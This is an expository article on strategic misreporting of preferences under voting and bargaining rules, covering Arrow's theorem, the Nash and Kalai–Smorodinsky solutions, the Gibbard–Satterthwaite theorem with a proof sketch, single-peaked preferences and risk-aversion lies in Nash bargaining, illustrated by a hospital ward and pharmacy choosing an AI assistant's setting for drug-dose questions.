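# Strategic misreporting of preferences to voting rules and bargaining mechanisms

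## Two ways to turn reported preferences into a decision

Voting rules and bargaining rules turn what several people say they want into one decision. A voting rule uses ballots, which usually rank the options, while a bargaining rule uses numbers for how much each party would gain from each possible agreement. Both depend on information that only the parties have, and a party can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting, which means stating a false preference or lying about what it would get if the talks failed.

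Suppose a hospital's emergency ward and pharmacy share an AI assistant and must decide how it handles questions about drug doses. The assistant could answer every question in full (option x), answer and send a copy to a pharmacist for checking (option y), or refuse and refer the question to a pharmacist (option z). The ward likes x best and z least, and the pharmacy has the opposite ranking. They could vote or bargain, and the two procedures require different information about the two departments.

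### Rankings and utilities

The modern theory of voting on rankings starts with Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Arrow looked for a rule that turns individuals' orderings of the alternatives into one ordering for the whole community. Majority comparison, the obvious candidate, can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks the alternatives A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arrow's theorem shows that the problem is not limited to majority comparison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, no procedure meets certain conditions on the autonomy of the people and the rationality of their preferences.

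One of those conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, bears directly on misreporting. It requires that the choice among some options depend only on how people rank those options. Arrow's counterexample is a points system of the kind clubs use, with 4 points for first place, then 3, 2 and 1. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. Without y, whom every voter ranks below x, the points are 3, 2 and 1, and x and z tie at 7. So where voters rank a losing candidate can affect who wins, and every voter is free to move a losing candidate up or down.

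An *ordinal report* ranks the options without showing how strongly a person prefers one to another. Arrow assumed that utility cannot be measured in any sense relevant to welfare economics, so in his view people could report only a ranking.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) instead gave each party a utility function of the type that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed a few years earlier, which gets its numbers from choices under risk. Suppose the ward can choose between y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise, and p rises from zero until the ward is indifferent between them. If that happens at p = 0.6, and the scale gives x the value 1 and z the value 0, then y has utility 0.6, because the lottery is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0. A *cardinal report* is a list of such numbers.

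The numbers have no natural unit or zero. If u describes a person's choices, so does au + b for any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* gives an example in which milk scores 4, coffee 8 and tea 10. It makes no sense to say that coffee is twice as good as milk, but the step from coffee to tea is half the step from milk to coffee on any scale.

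Nash's solution also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. The *disagreement point* lists each party's utility in that case, which is the value of its *outside option*. Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine small objects between them. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Using the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Their utilities are on different scales, so the theory gives no basis for comparing the two gains.

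Both articles treat the preferences as known. Arrow started from "known individual tastes", and Nash assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". The parties can misreport their preferences once a rule has to rely on what they say.

### Four rules for cardinal reports

Let uᵢ denote the utility that party i gets from an outcome and dᵢ its utility under disagreement. All the rules below except the last are limited to outcomes that leave no party worse off than under disagreement.

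- The **Nash solution** maximises the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).
- The **Kalai–Smorodinsky rule** maximises the smaller of the two ratios (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ), where bᵢ is the most that party i could get from any agreement the other would still accept. Each party ends up, where possible, with the same fraction of its best hope.
- The **egalitarian rule** maximises the smaller of the two gains uᵢ − dᵢ.
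- The **0–1 scaled sum** maximises the total of (uᵢ − wᵢ) / (mᵢ − wᵢ), where wᵢ and mᵢ are party i's utilities for its worst and best options. It makes no use of the disagreement point.

Theorists defend such rules with axioms. Nash showed that his is the only rule with four properties: it leaves no mutual gain unused, it treats parties in symmetric positions alike, it does not depend on the choice of scale, and its outcome stays the same if options that were not chosen are removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the last property, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), they replaced it with a form of monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new agreements become possible and the other side's best possible outcome stays the same. The Nash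 solution can violate this requirement.

An example from Kıbrıs shows how the rules differ. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union wants it low, the candidate wants it high, and each gets zero utility if the talks fail. At first the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t. Then the candidate's utility changes to √t, which means it dislikes risk. In a separate variation, the Union's utility doubles to 2(1 − t) while its preferences stay the same. Kıbrıs gives the tariffs for the first three rules, and the two rows for sums follow from the formulas.

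| Rule | Union 1 − t, candidate t | Union 1 − t, candidate √t | Union 2(1 − t), candidate t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Egalitarian | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 0–1 scaled sum | all tariffs tie | 0.25 | all tariffs tie |
| Raw sum | all tariffs tie | 0.25 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows what happens when the Union doubles its numbers, which only changes the unit. The outcome stays the same under Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and the scaled sum. Under a raw sum, the Union gets everything it wants. Under the egalitarian rule, the Union does worse, because it appears to gain so much from any deal that the rule requires it to make concessions. It would have done better to halve its numbers. Parties therefore have an incentive to inflate their reports under a raw sum and deflate them under the egalitarian rule.

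If a party changes the zero of its utility scale by adding the same constant to all its utilities, including the one for disagreement, the outcome stays the same under all five rules. A party that raises only its disagreement utility is making a claim about its outside option, which does affect the first three rules. Kıbrıs notes that a suitably weighted sum can be unaffected by changes of either unit or zero, and credits the idea to Dhillon and Mertens (1999).

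A good reason to want a rule that ignores the unit of utility is that behaviour cannot reveal the unit, yet a raw sum depends on it. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, point out that two people whose utilities differ only in unit and zero have the same preferences over all lotteries. They will make the same choices under any procedure, at least where the best choice is unique, so no rule that relies on honest self-interest can give them different outcomes.

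A rule that ignores the scale of reported utilities is still open to misreports. The middle column of the table shows that every rule responds to the shape of the candidate's utility, which is what a cardinal report adds to a ranking. This dependence on shape also weakens the textbook claim that the Nash rule avoids comparing people because it ignores each party's unit and zero. The Institute for New Economic Thinking article disputes that claim. When two people split a cake, the Nash rule picks the division at which an extra crumb would add the same percentage to each person's total gain. This compares the two people, though in an unusual way. The article's view seems more useful for studying misreporting, since a party can misstate a percentage gain.

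Without cardinal information, a bargaining rule may have little basis for choosing an outcome. If two people both want more cake, their rankings of the possible divisions are exact opposites whatever their attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs cites a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley that, with infinitely many alternatives, a two-party bargaining rule that uses only the order of the utilities must either give one fixed party all it can get or always choose disagreement. With a finite list of options, many other rules exist.

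*Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) attempts a middle way. Each of two parties scores a proposed lottery by the probability that a random lottery, drawn from a distribution common to both, would be no better for that party. Both scores are probabilities, so they share a scale without anyone comparing utilities. But the method still needs each party's ordering of *lotteries*. That ordering contains the same strength-of-preference information as a utility function, and a party could misreport it.

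### Three standards of honesty

Let f stand for a rule that turns reports into an outcome. The strictest standard is that f is *strategyproof*: an honest report is at least as good for each party as any other, whatever the others report. In symbols, for every true utility function uᵢ, every alternative report rᵢ and every combination r₋ᵢ of reports from the others,

uᵢ(f(uᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)).

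If a voting rule never rewards misreporting, nobody has to guess what anyone else will say. But when at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that the only such rules are dictatorial, meaning they always pick the favourite of one fixed person.

A rule is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if honesty is best on average, given a party's beliefs about the others and provided that they are honest. Börgers and Postl apply this to a couple who rank an Italian, an English and a Chinese restaurant in opposite orders. Let t be one partner's true utility for the English compromise, on a scale where the favourite has 1 and the worst has 0. A report of s leads, averaging over what the other partner might say, to the favourite with probability p(s) and to the compromise with probability q(s). Honesty is then best if

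p(t) + q(t)·t ≥ p(s) + q(s)·t

for every true value t and every report s. The averages depend on how likely the other partner's various tastes are, so a rule that passes this test under one set of beliefs can fail it under another.

The other approach is to let the parties lie and work out what happens. In the *misreporting game*, each party chooses what to report, f turns the reports into an outcome, and each party judges that outcome by its true utility. An equilibrium is a list of reports in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Kıbrıs describes this approach as the standard technique for finding the "real" outcome of a bargaining rule. Each rule has to be checked to see whether honest reports form an equilibrium and whether an equilibrium with dishonest reports still leads to a tolerable decision.

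The *revelation principle* largely justifies studying rules that simply ask people for their preferences, even though real negotiations involve offers, threats and several rounds of voting. If a procedure has an equilibrium in which each party's moves depend on its true preferences, a designer can build a new rule that collects preference reports and makes those same moves on each party's behalf. If a party could gain by lying to the new rule, it could also have gained in the old procedure by moving as someone with different preferences would, so the old procedure would not have been in equilibrium. Any outcome that some procedure reaches in equilibrium can therefore also be reached by a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium. It follows that if no such rule achieves a goal, no other procedure can achieve it in equilibrium.

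The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its scientific background to that year's economics prize, traces the first version to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and lists several researchers who independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium later in the decade. One of them, Roger Myerson, did so in a paper about bargaining, *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, which circulated in 1977 and appeared as an article in 1979.

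The principle guarantees a rule under which reporting honestly is an equilibrium, but this is usually not the original rule, whether that is the Nash solution or another. It is a different rule that builds in the effects of the lies people would tell under the original, and it may also have equilibria in which people lie.

### The ward and the pharmacy in numbers

The ward is party A and the pharmacy is party B. Each assigns 1 to its favourite option, 0.6 to the compromise and 0 to its worst option. If they cannot agree, the hospital leaves the assistant switched off, which each party considers exactly as bad as its worst option.

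| | x (answer in full) | y (answer and copy to pharmacist) | z (refuse and refer) | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A (ward) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Party B (pharmacy) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The parties may also agree on a lottery. If it gives x, y and z the probabilities p, q and r, A's utility is p + 0.6q and B's is r + 0.6q. A fair coin toss between x and z is worth 0.5 to each, slightly less than y. The parties' rankings would be the same whether y were worth 0.95 or 0.05 to each of them, so a rule that takes only ordinal reports cannot distinguish a compromise they both value highly from one they barely prefer to their worst outcome.

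The set-up is the same as Börgers and Postl's, except for the disagreement point. They let each party's value for the compromise vary and assume that only that party knows it. They also assume that everyone knows the rankings are opposed, but A can still lie about its value of 0.6 for the compromise. If the rankings are private too, A can claim to prefer z to y. And if nobody can check what the ward would do without the assistant, A can say that it has a rival product lined up and that failing to agree would be worth 0.4 to it.

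## False ballots and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, 1961–1980

A party that can submit only a ranking can lie only by putting the options in a false order. This can help the party under the Borda count, the points system from Arrow's counterexample with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in place of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose three voters have the true rankings ABCD, BACD and CBAD, from best to worst.

If all three voters are honest, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. Voter 1 prefers A and already gives it the maximum points, but can take points away from B by reporting ADCB.

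| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Voter 1 reports ADCB | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Now A wins. The lie works because D is so far behind that voter 1 can safely give it 2 points.

Under plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, a voter whose favourite has no chance can gain by falsely ranking a stronger option first. Endriss (2011), in *Logic and Social Choice Theory*, gives a stylised version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida. Bush is the first choice of 49% of voters, Gore of 40% and Nader of 11%, and Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush. Honest ballots elect Bush. If Nader's supporters put Gore first, Gore wins by 51% to 49%. Changing the result in this example takes a group of voters, but in a close enough race a single voter could do it.

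### From conjecture to theorem

Dummett and Farquharson (1961), in *Stability in voting*, thought it "unlikely that there is any voting procedure" under which an insincere vote can never help the person who casts it. Their article was mainly about a condition on preferences that makes the outcome of majority voting stable, and they made the conjecture in passing, as Salles recalls in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. The economist William Vickrey had come close to the same conjecture a year earlier. According to Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, Vickrey noted that nobody can manipulate a rule that satisfies Arrow's independence condition and never penalises an option for gaining support, and he conjectured that the converse also holds.

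Arrow's theorem did not settle the matter, because it concerns procedures that produce a complete ordering for society, while an election only has to produce a winner. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* raises the possibility that Arrow required too much, and that a rule that picks only a winner might escape his result.

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard proved the conjecture that no voting system can rule out strategic voting, for all significant systems in which chance plays no role. Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he could not publish the result as it stood in the thesis because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's article. He tied it more closely to Arrow's theorem in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974), a discussion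 paper that became a journal article in 1975.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule always picks exactly one winner.
- It makes no use of chance.
- At least three options can win, each for some combination of ballots.
- Every voter may submit any ranking of the options.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is dictatorial. So if a rule takes only the ward's and the pharmacy's rankings, and could select any of the three settings for the assistant, either the same department always gets its favourite or a department can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

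The theorem fails without any one of the four conditions. A rule that always picks A gives nobody a reason to lie, but only one option can win. Only options that can win count, and there may be fewer of these than options on the ballot. Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, points out that Satterthwaite's version allows for this by giving the dictator the best of the options that can win. Chance also makes a difference, since drawing one voter by lot and adopting that person's favourite is strategyproof.

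The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes a single winner. Most familiar rules can produce ties, but allowing ties only slightly widens the choice of rules that never reward lying. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, describes the best-known extension to rules that may return several winners, published by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz in 2000. It considers optimists, who judge a set of winners by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. If there are at least three options, each can be the sole winner, and neither kind of voter ever gains by lying, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

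### Why only a dictator is left

The first of the proof's two parts shows that every strategyproof rule is *strongly monotonic*. This means that if option A wins, it still wins after voters change their ballots, as long as no option moves from below A to above A on any ballot. Voters may otherwise reorder the options however they like.

The Borda count lacks this property. When voter 1 reports ADCB, A wins. If voter 1 switches to ABCD, B wins, even though A is still at the top of the ballot. This same pair of ballots gave voter 1 a reason to lie, as does any pair that violates the property.

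To see why, suppose that A wins when one voter submits ballot L, but B wins when that voter switches to ballot M. Suppose also that every option ranked below A on L is still below A on M. There are two possibilities.

- M ranks A above B. Then a voter whose true ranking is M would do better to report L, which makes A win.
- M ranks B above A. Then L must also rank B above A, since no option rose above A. A voter whose true ranking is L would do better to report M, which makes B win.

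In both cases somebody can gain by lying, so a strategyproof rule must keep A as the winner. If several voters change their ballots, the argument applies to each change in turn.

It follows that an option at the top of every ballot must win. Since A is one of the possible winners, there must be some set of ballots for which A wins. Move A to the top of each of these ballots, then rearrange the other options. No option moves above A at any point, so A keeps winning.

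The second part shows that strong monotonicity, with three or more possible winners, produces a dictator. Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a short argument that is easiest to follow with exactly three options. At first every voter reports ACB, so A wins. Each voter in turn then changes their ballot first to ABC and then to BAC. The change to ABC cannot affect the result, because nothing has risen above A. The change to BAC can only leave A winning or make B win. C cannot win, because swapping A and B leaves C in the same position relative to both, so C would have won before the swap as well.

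Once everyone reports BAC, B must win. So there is some voter k whose change of ballot switches the winner from A to B. The first two rows of the table show the ballots just before and just after k's ballot changes.

| Step | Voters before k | Voter k | Voters after k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAC | ABC | ACB | A |
| 2 | BAC | BAC | ACB | B |
| 3 | BCA | BAC | CAB | B |
| 4 | BCA | ABC | CAB | A |
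| 5 | CBA | ACB | CAB | A |
| 6 | CBA | ACB | CBA | A |

Each later row follows from the ones above it.

- **Step 3.** The other voters move A down, but B keeps its position relative to every other option, so B still wins.
- **Step 4.** Only voter k's order of A and B differs from step 3, so the winner is A or B. If it were B, then B would also win at step 1, where it has the same options above and below it on every ballot. But A wins at step 1, so A wins here too.
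- **Step 5.** C moves, but nothing rises above A, so A still wins.
- **Step 6.** The voters after k swap A and B, so again the winner is A or B. Every ballot now ranks C above B. If B won, it would go on winning after everyone moved C to the top, and yet an option at the top of every ballot has to win. So the winner is A.

At step 6, A wins although everyone except k ranks it last. We can change these ballots into any others that have A at the top of k's ballot without moving anything above A. So A wins whenever k ranks it first, however the others vote.

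By the same argument, some voter can always secure B and some voter can always secure C. These must all be the same voter, because if one voter could always secure A and another could always secure B, the rule would need two winners when each ranked their own option first. Voter k is therefore a dictator.

The argument uses the third option in steps 5 and 6. With only two options, it cannot go past step 2, where k is just the voter who tips the majority and has no special power once the other ballots change.

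Reny sets the proof out this way to show that almost the same steps prove Arrow's theorem, with independence of irrelevant alternatives in place of strong monotonicity. In the Borda example, voter 1 changes the contest between A and B by moving C and D, which is the kind of influence that Arrow's independence condition forbids. Gibbard's original proof relied on Arrow's theorem. Satterthwaite's used induction on the number of voters and options, and he referred readers to his thesis for some of its many cases. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow 2026) derives the theorem from Arrow's in a form that a computer can verify, so readers no longer have to take such case-checking on trust.

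### Procedures without rankings

Gibbard also proved a more general result than the theorem about rankings. It covers any *game form*, which is a procedure without chance in which people's actions determine an outcome. The actions may be ballots of any design, or complete plans for several rounds of voting. A strategy is *dominant* for a player if it serves that player at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard showed that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes, and every player has a dominant strategy for every ranking they might hold, then one player is a dictator, meaning that for each outcome this player has a strategy that brings it about whatever the others do.

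This result follows from the ranking theorem by the same argument as the revelation principle. A new rule that collects rankings and plays each person's dominant strategy for them gives nobody a reason to lie, because no other strategy could do better.

Every outcome of the original procedure remains possible under the new rule. If some actions lead to outcome x and every player ranks x first, the players can switch one by one to their dominant strategies without changing the outcome, because no switch can leave a player with something worse than x. The new rule is therefore strategyproof and has at least three possible winners, so it has a dictator. By the same argument, the dictator can also force any outcome in the original procedure.

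The wider theorem makes no reference to honesty, which is useful because some ballots have no obvious honest version. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* mentions systems in which voters grade the candidates. Suppose each voter gives every option between 0 and 10 points and the highest total wins. If a voter prefers A to B and B to C, and gives A 10 points and C none, there is no obvious honest score for B.

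| Totals from all the other voters | A | B | C | What this voter should give B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is the main threat to A | 20 | 25 | 10 | Fewer than 5, so that A wins |
| A cannot win | 10 | 20 | 28 | More than 8, so that B beats C |

No ballot is best in both situations, so a voter can know exactly how good B is and still not know what to write. The same difficulty arises in approval voting, where voters mark as many options as they find acceptable. Endriss notes that sincere voting is easier to secure there, since the ballot is not a ranking. A voter never needs to approve an option while leaving out one they like better. But whether to approve only A or both A and B still depends on the other ballots.

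So replacing rankings with scores does not avoid the theorem's conclusion. If anything, scores give more ways to misreport to voters, who can exaggerate a preference as well as reverse it.

### What a voter has to know

The theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule of this kind lets a voter gain from a false ballot in at least one situation, but this implies little about practice. Vlek stresses that people are not always able to manipulate a manipulable rule, and lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why they may not. The theorem also does not show how common the opportunities are. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues proved, however, that for three options a random false ballot succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options.

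To benefit from a false ballot, a voter needs to know something about the other ballots. Suppose voter 1 again has the true ranking ABCD and considers the false ballot ADCB, but the other two voters now report BDCA and DBCA. If voter 1 is honest, B wins with 7 points to D's 5. With the false ballot, which elected voter 1's first choice in the opening example, voter 1's last choice, D, wins with 7 points to B's 5.

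Limited information sometimes removes the incentive to misreport. Under the veto rule, each voter names one option to reject, and the option with the fewest rejections wins. Endriss reports that this rule is strategyproof if all voters know about the ballots is which option would win. He says there are few positive results of this type so far.

The theorem also does not address whether lying does harm. In the Borda example, voter 1's lie elects A instead of B, although a majority prefers B. In the Florida example, the lie elects Gore, who would beat either of the others in a two-way vote. If several people lie at once, the result can be bad for all of them. Suppose voter 2 in the opening example expects voter 1 to push B down, and responds with the ballot BDCA to push A down. Then A and D have 4 points each, and B and C tie on 5. If the tie-break favours C, both voters get their third choice.

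### Two options, or a single line

The simplest escape is to have only two options. Under majority rule, voting for the option one likes less can only help it win, so a voter gains nothing by lying. Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and makes a leading or tied option the sole winner if it gains any support.

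This exception does not cover a larger choice broken into a series of two-way votes. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, and they vote first between A and B, then between the winner and C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, the first voter's last choice. If that voter instead supports B in the first round, B beats A and then C. The theorem applies to the procedure as a whole, which has three possible winners even though each vote has only two options.

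A more useful way around the theorem is to limit the preferences that voters may hold. Moreno and Walker point out that the original theorem allows participants to report any ordering of the options, so it leaves open whether a rule could do better when the options have some natural structure, the classic case being a line. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied *single-peaked* preferences, where the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Weymark describes the options in Black's setting as quantities of a public good, or candidates on a left–right spectrum. Farquharson (1966), in *Voters' Preference*, a letter to the *Spectator*, thought it reasonable to assume that British politics fitted this pattern, so that Conservatives would generally prefer the Liberals to Labour.

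With single-peaked preferences, the *median rule* is strategyproof. Each voter reports a peak, and the rule picks the middle one. Suppose five hospital departments must decide what percentage of the assistant's answers about drug doses a pharmacist should check, and their true peaks are 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100. The median is 30. If the department that wants 60 reported 100, the median would still be 30. If it reported 20, the median would fall to 20, which is further from 60. A department whose peak is not the median can change the result only by reporting a peak on the other side of the median, which moves the result further from its true peak.

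If the hospital averaged the five reports instead, honest answers would give 40. Because every report moves the average, the department that wants 60 could raise the result to 48 by reporting 100.

The median, 30, also beats every other figure in a two-way majority vote. The departments with peaks at 30, 60 and 100 all prefer 30 to any lower figure, and those with peaks at 0, 10 and 30 all prefer it to any higher one. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black with both this result and the discovery that the median rule is strategyproof. In his 2024 lecture, Endriss treats the rule's strategyproofness as a folklore result closely related to Black's theorem.

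Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules under which voters report only their peaks. He showed that if such a rule is strategyproof, treats voters alike and never picks an outcome when another would suit everyone better, it picks the median of the voters' peaks and some fixed extra ballots, fewer in number than the voters. These extra ballots are usually called phantom voters, as in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021). With five departments and four phantoms at 0, the rule picks the lowest peak. With all four phantoms at 20, the result is 20 unless all five departments want more or all five want less, so a designer can build in a default without giving anyone a reason to lie.

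Both opening examples fit Black's condition. The three voters in the Borda example have single-peaked preferences along the line A, B, C, D, with peaks at A, B and C. The median rule therefore picks B, and voter 1 cannot change the result to A. In the Florida example, the line runs from Bush through Gore to Nader, and the median voter's first choice is Gore, so Nader's supporters would get Gore with honest ballots.

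But single-peakedness is a strong assumption. With three options on a line, it allows four of the six possible rankings, and with five options, only 16 of the 120. The guarantee does not cover voters who hold other rankings.

The guarantee is also hard to keep when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose three voters have peaks at the corners of a triangle, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own peak. Any point in the plane lies off at least one side of the triangle, and a small move towards that side brings the outcome closer to the peaks at both ends of it. So for every possible outcome, there is another point that a majority prefers, and no point wins every two-way vote as Black's median does in one dimension.

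The hospital could still take the median in each dimension. Jennings and colleagues cover this kind of case, provided that preferences are *separable*, meaning that what a voter wants in one dimension does not depend on the outcome in the other. The rule can fail when preferences are not separable. Suppose three departments must set the percentage of dose questions that the assistant answers and the percentage of those answers that a pharmacist checks. The ward's ideal is 60% for both, but its main concern is that checking should keep pace with answering. The other two departments' ideals are 20% answered with 0% checked, and 100% answered with 20% checked.

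If the ward is honest, the medians are 60 answered and 20 checked, which leaves most of the answers unchecked. If it claims to want only 20 answered, the medians are 20 answered and 20 checked, which it prefers. The ward cannot know what to report about answering until it knows how the vote on checking will turn out.

Many real decisions have linked parts like this, and separability is a special case even among simple preferences. If the outcomes a voter likes equally well form ellipses around the peak, the preferences are separable only when the ellipses' axes are parallel to the two dimensions. If the ellipses are tilted, the best figure in one dimension depends on the figure in the other, and the voter may again have a reason to lie.

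## Exaggerated utilities in bargaining, 1977–2020

Under the Nash rule, a party can sometimes choose its best lie without knowing anything about the other side, whereas a voter who wants to gain from a false ballot has to guess what the other ballots contain.

Suppose two parties divide one unit of a good and get nothing if they fail to agree. Party A's utility is the square root of its share, s. A therefore dislikes risk, and values a guaranteed quarter of the good as much as an even chance of getting the whole. Party B's utility is its share, 1 − s, and B reports it honestly.

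| A reports | Nash product | A's share | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √s (honest) | √s × (1 − s) | 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| s (false) | s × (1 − s) | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

A gains by claiming not to mind risk.

### Why it pays to look bold

The Nash rule picks the split at which a little more of the good would raise each party's reported utility by the same percentage. If A's share is s, that percentage for A is proportional to 1/(2s) under the honest report and to 1/s under the false one. Under the honest report, the two parties' figures are equal at s = 1/3, where both are 1.5. The false report raises A's figure there to 3, so the rule increases A's share to s = 1/2, where both figures are 2.

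Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a party gets more if its opponent is replaced by someone who ranks the sure outcomes in the same way but is more risk-averse. For the Nash rule, if u is a party's utility for its share, with u = 0 under disagreement, a more risk-averse version of that party has utility φ(u), where φ is increasing and concave and φ(0) = 0. Its percentage gain in utility from a little more of the good is φ′(u)u′/φ(u). Since φ(u) ≥ uφ′(u), this is never more than u′/u, the gain of the less risk-averse version. The more risk-averse party appears to gain proportionately less from a larger share at every split, so it gets a smaller one.

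The theorem compares honest people with different tastes. But a bargaining rule responds only to reports, so a cautious party can get a bold party's share by imitating its report.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that only some kinds of boldness help. The outcome depends on a party's attitude to gambles that might end in breakdown or a bad deal, not on its attitude to gambles among good deals. In the example, A could report a utility that rises in a straight line up to half the good and hardly at all after that. A would then seem very reluctant to risk a half share for a larger one, but would still get 1/2.

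The advice to look bold also assumes that no agreement can leave a party worse off than disagreement. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that aversion to risk can be an advantage when this assumption fails, because a cautious party then needs better terms to accept the risk of a loss. For example, suppose B hires A for a project that succeeds with probability 1/2. B benefits by 20 either way and pays A a fee only if the project succeeds, while failure costs A 10. If both truthfully report that they care only about average gains, the Nash rule sets the fee at 25. If A instead exaggerates its aversion to risk by claiming that losses hurt it twice as much as they really do, the fee rises to 30.

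The economist Martin Osborne found a similar reversal in a model of bargaining as a war of attrition, where a party may want to appear more risk averse than it is. Whether a party benefits from overstating or understating its risk aversion therefore depends on the Nash formula and on what the parties are dividing.

### A lie that works against any opponent

*Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1977) and *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) identified the best report when only attitudes to risk are private. Everyone knows how each party ranks the sure outcomes. A party may report any concave utility function that fits its ranking, so it cannot claim to enjoy risk. Under the Nash rule, a dominant strategy is to report the *least concave* of these functions, the one that shows the least dislike of risk.

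With a single good, the least concave function is a straight line. Of all the concave functions that start at zero, it gives the highest percentage gain in utility from a small increase in share, equal to 1/s at every share s. As A's share grows, A's percentage gain falls, while B's rises because B has less. The Nash split is where the two are equal. A higher percentage gain for A at every share moves the split in A's favour, whatever concave function B reports. The same is true for B, so both report straight lines and each gets half.

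The result extends to several goods. In an example from Gómez's *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (2003), A's utility is the fourth root of the product of its amounts of two goods, and B's is the square root of the product of its own amounts. If both report honestly, A gets a third of each good. A's dominant strategy is to report the square root as well, which leads to an equal division. B's honest report is already the least concave one, so B cannot gain by lying.

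Unlike a voter, a party that bargains over a single good can decide in advance how to lie, and anyone who runs the procedure can predict the lie. The lie also does limited damage. The parties split the good equally, which they could have done without a bargaining rule, and A no longer gets a smaller share for disliking risk. Gómez objects that this outcome favours the more cautious party, which has more room to lie. But an equal split seems at least as easy to defend as one that gives A a third because A is afraid of ending up with nothing.

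Gómez's stronger objection concerns the ban on reports that show a taste for risk. An arbitrator could enforce the ban, but in open negotiations a party willing to lie about its utility has no reason to limit itself to a straight-line report. Suppose B reports the square root of its share. A gets 2/3 of the good by reporting a straight line, but 3/4 by reporting 1 − √(1 − s), which implies a taste for risk. If B instead reports a straight line, this second report leaves A worse off. The two reports then imply that both parties would rather gamble for the whole good than share it, and in Gómez's version of the game a coin toss decides who gets everything. The coin toss is worth 0.50 to the A of the opening example, compared with 0.71 for half the good.

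Without the ban, no single lie is best against every opponent. In Gómez's example with two goods, A can end up with any share from 1/4 to 1/2 in equilibrium. A party that can commit to its report first has an advantage, because it can choose the equilibrium it likes best.

### The ward and the pharmacy under the Nash rule

The ward (A) and the pharmacy (B) rank the assistant's three settings in opposite orders, and each truly values the compromise y at 0.6. If everyone knows the rankings, a department can lie only about this number. If both report it honestly, the outcome is y, and each department gets 0.6.

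Suppose A reports a value of a for y and B is honest. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the Nash rule picks a lottery that gives x with probability

p = (1 − 2a) / (2(1 − a))

and y otherwise. With a = 0.41, p is about 0.15. A's true utility is then 0.6 + 0.4p, or 0.66, and B's is 0.6(1 − p), or 0.51. The lie is of the same kind as before. A claims that it would give up a certain y for a 41% chance of x, when it would really need a 60% chance, so it pretends to be less afraid of ending up with z.

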